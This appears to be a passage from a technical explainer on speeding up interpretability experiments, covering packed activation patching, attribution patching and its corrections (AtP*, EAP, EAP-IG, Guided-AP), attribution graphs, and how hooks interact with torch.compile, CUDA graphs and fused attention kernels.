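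The simplest way to keep positions aligned is to use a template in which every prompt has the same number of tokens. In a study of how Pythia-6.9B represents gender, Wu and colleagues used only sentences of the form "John walked because he", with names chosen to keep the length at four tokens, so position 1 has the same role in every row. If the prompts vary more, the researcher can record the column of each role, such as "second name" or "last token of the subject", for every prompt and fill the position list from that table. It is harder to align names of different lengths. "Colosseum" has four tokens in Llama's vocabulary and "Louvre" has fewer, so there is no natural way to pair every token, and researchers usually patch only the last one.

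### Edge patching with masks

Patching an edge changes what one component receives from another, while every other component still receives the original value. Using a separate hook for each edge becomes slow when a search like ACDC has removed thousands of edges. *How To Do Patching Fast* describes how the AutoCircuit library replaces those hooks with masks, and credits the method to Li and colleagues (2023).

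AutoCircuit treats every component that writes to the residual stream as a source. GPT-2 Small has 157 sources: 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the token embedding. The model first runs on the prompt that supplies the replacement values, and each source writes its output into its own slot of a tensor with shape

[n_sources, batch, seq, d_model]

where seq is the number of tokens and d_model the length of the residual stream vector. The model then runs on the prompt under test. A second tensor of the same shape collects each source's output as the pass reaches it. Before a component d computes anything, a wrapper around it corrects its input:

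input to d ← input to d + Σ mask[d, s] × (patch[s] − current[s])

The sum runs over all earlier sources s. The edge from s to d keeps its value if mask[d, s] is 0 and gets the value from the other prompt if mask[d, s] is 1. A mask with a single 1 therefore does the same as the hook for heads A and B described earlier.

This works because the residual stream is a plain sum of outputs. Most current models normalise only the copy of the stream that each component reads, and they do so after the correction, so the sum stays intact. The method would fail in BERT (2018), which normalises the stream itself after each addition.

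The pass performs the same multiplications however many 1s the mask contains. *How To Do Patching Fast* compares the running time of AutoCircuit with that of the original ACDC code, which uses hooks. The ACDC code's running time depended heavily on how many edges the circuit kept, while AutoCircuit's did not. But the test model had only two layers and half a million parameters, and AutoCircuit also saved time by reusing layers. The post calls the comparison unfair for that reason and offers only a guess that the ratio would be similar in larger models.

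As described, AutoCircuit's mask has no row dimension, so it patches the same edges in every prompt in a batch. Adding a row dimension would let each row test a different set of edges. ACDC could then test its next 32 edges in one pass, using the approach suggested earlier.

Memory limits how far this scales. With a batch of 32 rows and 20 tokens per row, each of the two tensors takes

157 × 32 × 20 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.3 GB

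in GPT-2 Small, with four bytes per number. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,201 sources, and its residual stream has 8,192 entries. In bf16, with two bytes per number, that gives

5,201 × 32 × 20 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 55 GB

and the method needs two such tensors. Together with 140 GB of weights, they would fill more than three H100s for 32 prompts of one short sentence each. The arithmetic grows too. In GPT-2 Small, the masked sums add about a fifth to the operations of a forward pass. The larger model has some 39 million edges into its heads if each head has its own queries, keys and values, and the sums would take over four times as many operations as the forward pass itself. Llama's 70B models share keys and values among groups of heads, which roughly halves this.

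A sweep that patches one edge at a time can avoid most of this memory use. With no other edges patched, head A's current output is the same as in the unpatched run, so the software can compute every difference once and add the right one in each row. For a single pair of 20-token prompts in the 70B model, the differences take up 1.7 GB. Only a search that accumulates patches needs the full tensor of current outputs.

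### Lower precision for the rest of the model

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each ACDC run without testing more edges per run. A GPU can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, and the 8-bit numbers take a quarter of the memory. But ACDC fails if the whole model uses them. In the paper's 8-bit format, the numbers between 8 and 16 are a whole unit apart, so 10 + 0.4 rounds to 10. The effect of one patched edge is often that small relative to the rest of the stream, and rounding erases it. On the John and Mary task, Wang, Yang and colleagues scored the edges that each method kept against the circuit that researchers had found by hand, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. ACDC scored 0.98 in full precision and 0.53 in 8 bits.

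PAHQ keeps only the head at the start of the tested edge in 32 bits. The other heads use 8 bits, and the MLPs use bf16. The 32-bit weights stay in the CPU's memory. Because ACDC tests one edge at a time, the required head is known in advance, and its weights can be loaded while the GPU is computing in low precision. On one H20, a data-centre GPU with 96 GB of memory, the search in GPT-2 Small fell from 99 minutes to just under 21, and memory use fell from 6.2 to 4.2 GB. The match with the known circuit was almost unchanged, at 0.96, but a measure of whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour fell more, from 0.92 to 0.85.

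It is hard to tell how much of the fivefold gain comes from lower precision. Without the overlap between loading and computing, PAHQ took 94 minutes, only slightly less than ordinary ACDC. The paper also mentions low-level improvements to scheduling and matrix multiplication. PAHQ itself adds the loading time that the overlap hides. GPT-2 Small's 32-bit weights take half a gigabyte and would fit in the H20's memory many times over.

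PAHQ also makes packing harder, because a batch that tests edges from fifty different heads needs all fifty in 32 bits. The paper lists this as a limitation. Its experiments on GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL did batch the tests, but only four to six at a time. The resulting circuits matched the full model much more closely than a gradient method's circuits did, with KL divergences of about 0.9 compared with 3.2 to 3.9. The paper does not compare PAHQ with ordinary ACDC at those sizes, because ACDC was too slow to run.

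### What packing can gain

Packing removes idle time and leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged. When the batches are large enough to keep the GPU busy, the time for a sweep is roughly

runs × tokens per run × operations per token / operations per second

The 120,000 head patches in GPT-2 XL require about 3.6 × 10^16 operations, at 100 tokens per run and about 3 billion operations per token. An H100 running at 40% of its peak would finish them in about 90 seconds, compared with 40 minutes when they are run one at a time. The 40% is an assumption. Large matrix multiplications alone can reach 80%, but attention, normalisation and the hooks run below that.

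Moderately sized batches are enough. In the 20 milliseconds that the CPU needs to launch GPT-2 XL's kernels, the GPU can process about 26 rows of 100 tokens at that speed. Extra rows therefore add almost no time until the batch reaches about 26 rows, after which the time per row stops falling and larger batches mainly use more memory.

Packing gives a much smaller speedup on a large model. The 70B model has 5,120 heads, so the same sweep takes 512,000 runs. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the sweep needs 7.2 × 10^18, or five GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of their peak. The work must be divided among several GPUs because the weights do not fit on one. At the H100's bandwidth, reading the 140 GB of weights takes 42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one 100-token row takes about 35, so the unpacked sweep would take only six GPU-hours if reading and computing overlap perfectly.

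With the same prompt, packing makes the GPT-2 XL sweep over twenty times faster but the 70B sweep only about 1.2 times faster. With a shorter prompt of 15 tokens, packing could speed up the 70B sweep eightfold, because the arithmetic takes 5 milliseconds while reading the weights still takes 42.

### Reusing what a patch leaves unchanged

The rows of a packed sweep are identical until the patch, so running each one in full repeats a lot of work. Starting each row at the patched layer, from a saved residual stream, avoids about half of the sweep's computation, as noted earlier. Also skipping the positions before the patch leaves about a quarter, so reuse can make the sweep up to about four times faster.

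The software skips the positions before the patch by reusing the KV cache from the unpatched run. For each row in the batch, it processes only the tokens from the patch onward, and these attend to the saved keys and values of the earlier tokens.

All rows can share one copy of that cache. KVBoost's *Batch Inference*, the documentation of a small inference library, explains that PyTorch's `expand` function makes one stored tensor appear in every row without copying it, while `repeat` makes real copies. In GPT-2 XL, the keys and values of a 60-token prefix take 18 MB in bf16, so a thousand copies would take 18 GB. The saving disappears if the model code later joins the shared keys and a row's new keys into one tensor, as ordinary PyTorch code often does, because joining copies them.

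Reuse then makes packing harder. A row that starts at layer 30 cannot share a pass with one that starts at layer 3, so the researcher has to group rows by starting point, and the smaller groups may not fill the GPU. In the GPT-2 XL sweep, grouping by layer still leaves enough rows, because each layer has 25 heads and 100 positions, or 2,500 rows. Grouping by position as well leaves groups of only 25 rows, many of them a few tokens long, and kernel launches limit the speed again. A good compromise is to group positions into blocks of ten and start each row at the beginning of its block. A row patched at position 67 then starts at position 61 and recomputes six tokens unnecessarily.

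| GPT-2 XL, 120,000 head patches | Passes | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| One patch per pass | 120,000 | 40 minutes |
| Packed, no reuse | 480 (250 rows each) | 91 seconds |
| Grouped by layer | 48 | 46 seconds |
| Grouped by layer and exact position | 4,800 | 49 seconds |
| Grouped by layer and block of ten positions | 480 | 26 seconds |

These estimates again assume 100 tokens, 20 milliseconds of launches for a full pass and 40% of peak speed, and they ignore the time to load saved activations. Cutting the time from 91 to 26 seconds is hardly worth a day of programming for a single prompt, but it may be worth it for a sweep over a thousand prompts.

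ACDC suits this kind of reuse because it works backwards from the output. When it tests the edges into a component in layer 9, every edge it has already removed leads into layer 9 or above. The layers below still compute their original values, and AutoCircuit keeps those values from earlier passes. Components in later layers have more incoming edges, so most tests happen near the output, where little of the model is left to run. In GPT-2 Small, the layers that need recomputing make up about 36% of the work, averaged over all edges into heads.

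On the 70B model, perfect reuse would cut the sweep from five GPU-hours to about 1.25 for one pair of prompts, but averaging over eight pairs would take ten. Attribution patching, the method Nanda's post is named after, estimates all 512,000 effects for a pair from two forward passes and one backward pass.

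## Replacing a sweep with a few gradient passes

An exact sweep measures each patch by running the model again. Attribution patching predicts the results from the slope of the score. Take one activation in the corrupted run, and let m(a) be the score when that activation has the value a and the layers after it respond as usual. An exact patch measures m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted). Over a small enough change, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so

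effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇m(a_corrupted)

For each entry of the activation, the gradient ∇m gives the rate at which the score changes when that entry changes. If a head's output had only two entries, with gradients of 2 and 1, and the patch changed them by 0.5 and −0.2, the estimated change in the score would be 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

One backward pass gives the gradient of the score with respect to every activation. It works back from the score layer by layer, using the chain rule to compute the gradient at each layer's input from the gradient at its output. Training uses the same pass to adjust the weights, but here the researcher keeps the gradients for the activations. One pass is enough for all the estimates because they all start from the same unpatched run. The full procedure is a forward pass on the clean prompt, a forward and a backward pass on the corrupted prompt,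 and then one multiplication and sum per component.

Nanda points out that the estimates are also additive. The estimates for an MLP's neurons add up to the estimate for the whole MLP, so finer detail takes almost no extra compute. Finer detail can make exact patching impractical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt, and an exact sweep would need a forward pass for each.

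### A 30,000-fold saving

Nanda estimates the saving for the sweep of 120,000 head patches in GPT-2 XL. Attribution patching replaces it with the equivalent of four forward passes, since a backward pass costs about as much as two:

120,000 / 4 = 30,000

Nanda calls the comparison "somewhat unfair" because the sweep can be run more efficiently. The two-stage sweep described earlier needs 3,200 runs, which lowers the ratio to 800. Reusing unchanged layers and positions cut the full sweep from 91 to 26 seconds, which lowers the ratio to under 9,000.

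The ratio also compares arithmetic, not time. With one prompt pair, kernel launches limit the speed of all three passes and leave the GPU idle part of the time. If a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and the backward pass perhaps twice that, attribution patching takes about 80 milliseconds, which is only about 300 times faster than the 26-second sweep. Batching many prompt pairs removes the idle time and restores the larger ratio.

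Half of an ordinary backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which attribution patching never uses. With those turned off, the backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and the total falls from the equivalent of four forward passes to three.

On the 70B model, the exact sweep takes five GPU-hours for one prompt pair, while the three passes take less than a GPU-second of arithmetic. Even if the researcher then runs a thousand exact patches to check the results, the total GPU time is still several hundred times less than for the sweep.

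### When the slope is misleading

Attribution patching relies on a linear approximation, which is good only for small changes. Nanda found that it works fairly well for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once.

Attention can make the gradient estimate wrong even for a small patch. Each attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores into weights that sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues note that when a patch changes only one token's key, that token's weight follows a sigmoid curve, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is the token's score relative to the others. The curve is steep around 0 and almost flat at both ends.

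Suppose that s is 8 in the current run, so the head gives the token a weight of 0.9997. With the key from the other prompt, s would be 0 and the weight 0.5. Suppose also that full attention to this token adds 4 to the model's score. An exact patch then changes the score by

4 × (0.5 − 0.9997) = −2.00

The slope at s = 8 is 4 × σ(8) × (1 − σ(8)) = 0.00134. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in s, which is −8, for an estimate of −0.011. That is nearly 200 times too small, so the token's key would end up far down the ranking.

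Patching in the opposite direction gives the opposite error. At s = 0 the slope is 1, so the estimate is +8 when the true effect is +2. This overestimate is less harmful because it puts the component near the top of the list, where researchers run an exact patch and find its real effect. They don't check the components at the bottom.

AtP\*, an improved method that Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, fixes the softmax problem by computing the softmax exactly. It calculates the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce, then uses the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. In the example, the weight changes by −0.4997 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 4, so the estimate is −2.00. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

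The second repair deals with cancellation between a component's direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.7, so the true total is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 17%, the estimated total is about 0.01, and the component seems to have almost no effect.

AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. If the indirect effect runs through one layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 2.0, and the adjusted average comes to about 0.19, which is still wrong but large enough for someone to check.

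The extra backward passes account for most of AtP\*'s compute. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so AtP\* takes the equivalent of about 100 forward passes, compared with 4 for the plain method and 120,000 for the sweep. In a test on Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that most of the improvement for attention came from the softmax repair, so a researcher with little compute could apply only that repair.

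### Scores for edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method from components to edges. Since the input to a component B is a sum, a small change in the contribution of an earlier component A affects B exactly as an equal change in the whole input would. The gradient for the edge is therefore the gradient at B's input:

score(A → B) = (A's output on the other prompt − A's current output) · gradient at B's input

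Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes the gradients at all the inputs in one backward pass, then combines them with the differences in output through a matrix multiplication. This scores all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, and EAP keeps the edges with the largest scores as the circuit.

EAP cannot use KL divergence, ACDC's usual metric. KL divergence is at its minimum when the model is unpatched, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used metrics such as the logit difference.

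The speedup over ACDC depends on the model and on which ACDC run is used for comparison. On GPT-2 Large, Wu and Barez give a drop from five hours to less than 10 seconds, which is a speedup of at least 1,800 times. On GPT-2 Small, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) timed EAP at 4 seconds on an H100. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) cites 8 minutes for ACDC on 50 John and Mary examples, which would make EAP about 120 times faster. The PAHQ paper, however, measured 99 minutes for ACDC on the same task.

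Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the exact effects of patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings. They found an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects, and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. Yet EAP was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that researchers had found by hand, on both the John and Mary task and the task with the years.

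These results conflict less than they appear to, because a circuit search only has to rank the important edges above the others, and the gap between them can be wide. On the John and Mary task, the scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for the rest. The R² also comes from a different task. On the docstring task, ACDC with KL divergence beat EAP.

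Agreement with a circuit found by hand is an imperfect test, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that quite different sets of edges can perform the same computation.

### More than one gradient

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. In the softmax example, the average slope at five evenly spaced points between s = 8 and s = 0 is 0.25, which gives an estimate of −2.00.

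EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, does this for all edges together. It runs the model on inputs that move in m steps from the corrupted prompt's token vectors to the clean prompt's, and averages the gradients:

score(e) = (e_clean − e_corrupted) · (1/m) × Σ gradient at step k

EAP-IG needs m forward and m backward passes, regardless of the number of edges. But it moves the whole input instead of moving one edge while everything else stays fixed, so it doesn't converge to the exact effect of a single patch, no matter how many steps it uses. It still has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

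More steps also don't help when the researcher wants to explain a single answer. Wu and Barez applied EAP-IG to individual multiple-choice questions about astronomy in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its circuits had to include about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges before they did better than randomly chosen ones, and extra steps made no difference. They blame noise in the gradients, which averages out over a dataset, and interactions between edges, which no score for a single edge can capture.

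Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct each component along its own path by adding the second term of the expansion:

effect ≈ δ · ∇m + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes. The software never builds this table, because a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 or above means the estimate cannot be trusted.

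In the softmax example, the second term is −0.043 and the reliability score is 4, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. But adding the correction barely helps, because the curve is almost flat where the calculation starts. Zhang and Wang's version, which takes several smaller steps, does much better.

| Method, softmax example | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.01 |
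| With the second term | −0.05 |
| Second term, five steps | −1.90 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −2.00 |
| AtP\*, softmax computed exactly | −2.00 |
| Exact patch | −2.00 |

The exact softmax step works well here because everything after it is linear. Zhang and Wang found that in real models, most of the error comes from later layers. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse.

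On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang put integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size, presumably because each component follows its own path, so components cannot share runs the way edges do in EAP-IG.

Their correction has the same weakness, because each component needs its own Hessian product, which takes one forward and two backward passes. An exact patch takes only one forward pass.

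### Correcting estimates with exact patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang timed 400 Hessian products, run one at a time, and 1,600 exact patches, run in batches of 16. One product took as long as about 15 patches, so they conclude that measuring a doubtful component with an exact patch is faster than correcting its estimate with a Hessian product.

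Their method, Guided-AP, also uses exact patches to improve the estimates of components that it never measures. Errors on a single prompt often lean the same way, so a small sample can reveal the typical error. For each layer, the method

1. estimates the effects of all the MLP neurons by attribution patching,
2. patches 64 neurons exactly, spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest,
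3. adds the median error of those 64 to every estimate that it has not checked,
4. patches the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates.

The obvious alternative is to spend the whole budget on the largest estimates. At equal running time, Guided-AP's error was 17 to 26% lower than this alternative's on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the sum of all the mistakes divided by the sum of all the effects.

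| Gemma-2-9B, one layer | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 s |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 s |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 s |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0% | 125 s |

Plain attribution patching was already accurate here because one neuron is a small activation, so Guided-AP removes only part of a small error. Both ways of using the budget also found the ten most important neurons almost perfectly. The correction is much more useful for accurately estimating the effects of thousands of neurons than for finding the main ones.

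Guided-AP's speed advantage varies just as much. On this task, it took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the error below 1%, while checking the largest estimates took 16.4. On subject–verb agreement, Guided-AP was slower, taking 1.25 seconds to reach the same error that checking 32 neurons reached in 0.4. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not get the error below 1%.

A component's error also tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues measured such errors for attention heads on 50 prompts and used them to correct average effects over 100 others. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% in both models tested. On the John and Mary type of task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They suspect selection bias, since the method had measured mostly heads with large estimates. Where the correction helped, it would take roughly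 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as its measurements required. With fewer prompts, that computation is better used for additional exact patches.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching needs only one backward pass because it estimates every effect on the same score. But an attribution graph shows how thousands of internal features contribute to one another, so each feature that receives contributions is a separate output.

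Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to explain a model's response to a single prompt. The nodes belong to a substitute model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. The transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a few active features. The method holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. This makes the direct path between two active features linear, so the gradient gives each contribution exactly, not as a first-order estimate. The contributions are exact only for the substitute, however, and Wu and Barez object that such substitutes often fail to reproduce the original model's activations faithfully and take a lot of compute to train.

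EAP needs only one backward pass because its score for the edge from A to B measures an effect on the final answer. In an attribution graph, the edge measures A's contribution to B itself, so the backward pass has to start at B and gives the contributions of all earlier features to B alone. A graph with 8,000 target features therefore takes 8,000 backward passes, which brings back the per-item computation that attribution patching had removed.

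The targets still need to be processed in batches, and the open-source library circuit-tracer lets the user set the batch size. If a batch holds 256 copies of the prompt and the gradient starts from a different feature in each copy, 8,000 targets take 32 backward passes. As in a packed patching sweep, batching reduces only the GPU's idle time. If the software uses the results so far to choose the next targets by their influence on the answer, each batch also has to wait for earlier ones.

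### Memory for the backward pass

When a GPU runs only a forward pass, it can discard a layer's intermediate values as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of those values again, in reverse order, so the GPU has to keep them for each layer until the backward pass reaches that layer.

With weight gradients turned off, a layer of GPT-2 XL stores roughly ten numbers for each entry of the residual stream: the inputs to its two normalisations, the queries, keys and values, the output of the heads, and the MLP's hidden values, which are four times as wide. A row of 100 tokens takes

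10 × 1,600 × 48 layers × 100 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 0.15 GB

A forward pass alone needs about one layer's share of this, or 3 MB. An H100 with 80 GB of memory can therefore hold about 500 rows with a backward pass and many thousands without one. A 70B Llama model, whose MLPs produce more intermediate values, needs about 2 GB per row for a backward pass. Its four GPUs could hold about 90 rows, or 4 or 5 if the prompts were 2,000 tokens long.

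Leaving the weight gradients on would be worse. They take as much memory as the weights themselves, another 140 GB for the 70B model.

Two code changes free memory for larger batches. A hook on the backward pass can multiply each gradient by the saved difference as soon as it is computed, keep one number per component and discard the gradient. Checkpointing, a technique from training, stores only the residual stream at the start of each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. For GPT-2 XL this cuts the stored values about tenfold but adds one forward pass. Recomputation also runs the forward hooks a second time, so a hook that appends activations to a list will store each one twice.

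### Screening and confirming

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to find candidates that researchers should then confirm with exact patches. Kramár and colleagues run the exact patches in order of estimated effect, largest first. On the 70B model, a thousand exact patches on a 100-token prompt take about 35 GPU-seconds when batched.

Checking the top-ranked components removes false positives but cannot find important components that the gradient ranked too low. Testing a random sample of the rest gives only weak reassurance. If 200 random patches all have negligible effects, then at 95% confidence up to 1.5% of the remaining 511,000 components, or over 7,000, could still matter. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components together, so that each run tests many at once. They repeat this with different subsets to bound the probability that a large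 effect remains undetected.

Even exact patching, done one component at a time, can miss components that matter only in combination. On the John and Mary task, a strict EAP cut-off removed some of the heads that stop the model from repeating the first speaker's name, because each head's individual score is small. Gu and colleagues avoided this by using EAP to discard only the weakest edges. They then ran edge pruning on the rest, a slower method that learns which edges to keep by evaluating them together. Edge pruning alone took 2,921 seconds on an H100. After the EAP screen, it took 1,579 seconds, kept four of the heads that EAP alone tends to lose, and matched the known circuit almost as well (0.76 accuracy, compared with 0.77).

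## Why hooks slow down each run

Batches and gradients help when an experiment consists of many short runs. They help much less with steering, or with a probe that runs while the model generates text. To finish a single answer sooner, the researcher has to shorten each decode step, but hooks make each step longer.

After PyTorch runs a layer, it looks up that layer's hooks in a dictionary and calls them one by one. A steering hook might compute `h + 4.0 * v`, which adds four times the steering vector `v` and launches two small kernels, one to multiply and one to add. In Llama-3.1-8B, putting this hook on all 32 layers makes 64 extra launches. At 14 microseconds each, they add 0.9 milliseconds to an eager decode step of about 16 milliseconds, or less than 6%.

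Optimised software can generate a token in about 5.3 milliseconds on the same kind of GPU, partly by keeping Python out of the decode step. An ordinary hook is a Python function, so researchers have to give up that optimisation to use one. Most of the slowdown comes from losing the optimisation rather than from running the hook itself.

Some hooks are slow even in eager execution. The CPU normally runs ahead and queues kernels while the GPU works. If a hook calls `.cpu()` to copy an activation into the CPU's memory, the CPU stops until the GPU has finished everything in the queue and sent the data. By then the queue is empty, so the GPU sits idle until the CPU launches another kernel. Printing an activation or calling `.item()`, which turns a one-element tensor into a Python number, has the same effect.

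### Compiled programs and graph breaks

Govedič, Zou and colleagues explain in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM* that PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, works in two stages. The front end goes through the Python code and records its tensor operations, and the data that passes between them, as a graph. The back end turns this graph into fewer and faster kernels. On a PyTorch benchmark of more than 80 models, compilation gave an average speedup of 1.8 to 2 times.

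Some lines of Python, such as a call that writes a file, have no equivalent in tensor operations. At such a line, the front end ends the graph, lets Python run the line, and starts another graph after it. This interruption, called a graph break, also happens at an `if` that depends on a value in a tensor. *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* (thomasjpfan, 2025) compiled a small function with such an `if` and got two graphs with a break between them. With the option `fullgraph=True`, which forbids breaks, the compiler raised an error.

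*PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023) explains that torch.compile traces a module's hooks together with the module, as long as the researcher attaches them before compiling and doesn't change them afterwards. The steering line then adds two operations to the graph without breaking it, and the compiler can optimise them like any others. But a hook that saves the activation to disk does break the graph, so putting one in each of 32 layers splits the program into at least 33 pieces. Python has to start each piece, and the compiler can't optimise across the breaks.

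Changing hooks after compilation is riskier. Constable writes that, by default, the compiled program does not check whether the hooks have changed, so a new hook may never run. The model then gives its usual answer, and the patch seems to have no effect. A setting turns the check on but slows the program. PyTorch versions may differ in this behaviour, so a useful check before trusting any null result is to attach a hook that sets a layer's output to zero, which should ruin the answer.

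Hooks can also slow a run by making PyTorch recompile the model. A compiled program is valid only under certain assumptions, for instance about the shape of its input. PyTorch stores these assumptions as guards and checks them on every call (Jain, 2025, *Inside torch.compile Guards*). If a guard fails, PyTorch recompiles the program. In *Timing model modules*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user attached hooks that recorded when each module started. PyTorch recompiled until it reached its recompilation limit, and the compiled model ended up slower than the uncompiled one. Without the hooks, the compiled model was faster. The recorded time differed on every call, which probably made a guard fail every time.

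A patching sweep can also trigger repeated recompilation if each patch changes the Python code or a number in it. If each recompilation takes ten seconds, the 1,008 patches of the Space Needle experiment would need nearly three hours of compiling, whereas the loop takes about 20 seconds in eager execution.

### Replay without Python

A CUDA graph removes Python from the run altogether. The software runs the forward pass once while CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, records each kernel with its settings and the memory addresses it uses. After that, the CPU launches the whole sequence with a single call. (This is a recording of kernels, unlike the compiler's graph of operations, though torch.compile can produce both.)

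NVIDIA's *Constraints*, a page from its guide to CUDA graphs, lists what a CUDA graph recording fixes: the kernels and their order, the shapes of the data, the memory addresses, and any ordinary number passed to a kernel. CPU code, including a Python hook, runs during the recording but not during replay. The replay repeats the kernels that the hook launched, but nothing else the hook did.

| Line in the hook | Result with a CUDA graph |
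|---|---|
| `h = h + v` | Every replay repeats the addition |
| `h = h + strength * v`, where `strength` is a Python number | Every replay uses the strength from the recording |
| `saved.append(h)` | The list gets one entry, which every replay overwrites |
| `x = h.cpu()` | The recording fails with an error |
| `if score > 0.5:`, where `score` is on the GPU | The recording fails with an error |

The errors are harmless because the researcher notices them. But if someone raises the steering strength from 4 to 8 and the replay still uses 4, the model writes the same text as before, and stronger steering appears to make no difference. A print statement in the hook won't reveal this because the replay skips it, as NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* points out.

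The `if` fails because Python needs a number from the GPU to decide which kernels to launch, and a recording cannot wait for that decision. CUDA 12.3 added a partial workaround called conditional nodes, which let the GPU pick a branch, but all the branches must be in the recording from the start. According to NVIDIA's *Handling Dynamic Patterns*, PyTorch 2.9 does not yet give Python users access to these nodes. PyTorch's *CUDAGraph Trees* (2023) is inconsistent, stating in one place that CUDA graphs can capture `torch.cond`, PyTorch's operator for branches, and in another that they don't support control flow. ezyang (2025) adds that such operators keep all branches in one compiled graph but have had little performance testing.

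A recording can also include a function that runs on the CPU at every replay. But that function isn't allowed to call CUDA, so it cannot launch the kernels that would apply a patch.

PyTorch makes a new recording for each input shape, so each prompt length needs its own. Before CUDA 12.4, every recorded kernel took 64 kilobytes of GPU memory. Llama-3.2-1B launches about 850 kernels in a prefill, so one recording would have taken 54 megabytes, and recordings for 100 prompt lengths would have taken 5.4 gigabytes. Padding the prompts to a few standard lengths avoids most of this memory use.

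When part of a forward pass cannot go into a CUDA graph, the software can record the pieces before and after it as graphs and run that part normally, which keeps some of the benefit. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) found that splitting the graph this way in a steering library reduced throughput by up to 39%, while simple steering inside the full graph reduced it very little.

### Values that never reach memory

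Compilers also speed up a model by fusing kernels. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP computes two vectors of 14,336 numbers per token, applies the SiLU function to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. If these last two steps run as separate kernels, the first writes its result to GPU memory and the second reads it back. A fused kernel does both steps on each number while it is still inside the processor, and writes only the product to memory.

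For 2,048 tokens in bf16, each of these blocks of numbers takes up 59 MB. The separate kernels read or write five blocks per layer, which takes about 88 microseconds on an H100. The fused kernel reads or writes only three, which takes about 53 microseconds, but it never writes the SiLU result to memory, so no hook can read it.

Recovering a value that fusion keeps out of memory adds little time. If the hook was there when PyTorch compiled the model, the compiler can generate a fused kernel that also writes out the SiLU result, which adds one memory write per layer. Even undoing the fusion completely would add only 35 microseconds per layer, or about 1.1 milliseconds over 32 layers, while multiplying by the weight matrices alone takes about 40 milliseconds for a prefill of this size. Govedič and colleagues report a similarly sized effect from fusing SiLU with the conversion of numbers to a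 smaller format, which raised the throughput of Llama 3.1 405B by up to 8%.

Attention is harder to hook because its fused kernel is usually hand-written, so the compiler cannot add an output to it. The intermediate values that the kernel doesn't output would also take a great deal of memory to store.

### FlashAttention

An attention head scores each token's query against the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and a softmax turns the scores into weights for mixing those tokens' values. Interpretability researchers often want these weights because they show which tokens the head reads from.

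The obvious implementation stores a score for every pair of tokens. With 16,384 tokens in bf16, that takes

16,384 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.54 GB

per head. The head's queries, keys, values and outputs take only about 4 MB each. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so a hook that saved every matrix would collect 550 GB, nearly seven times the memory of an H100.

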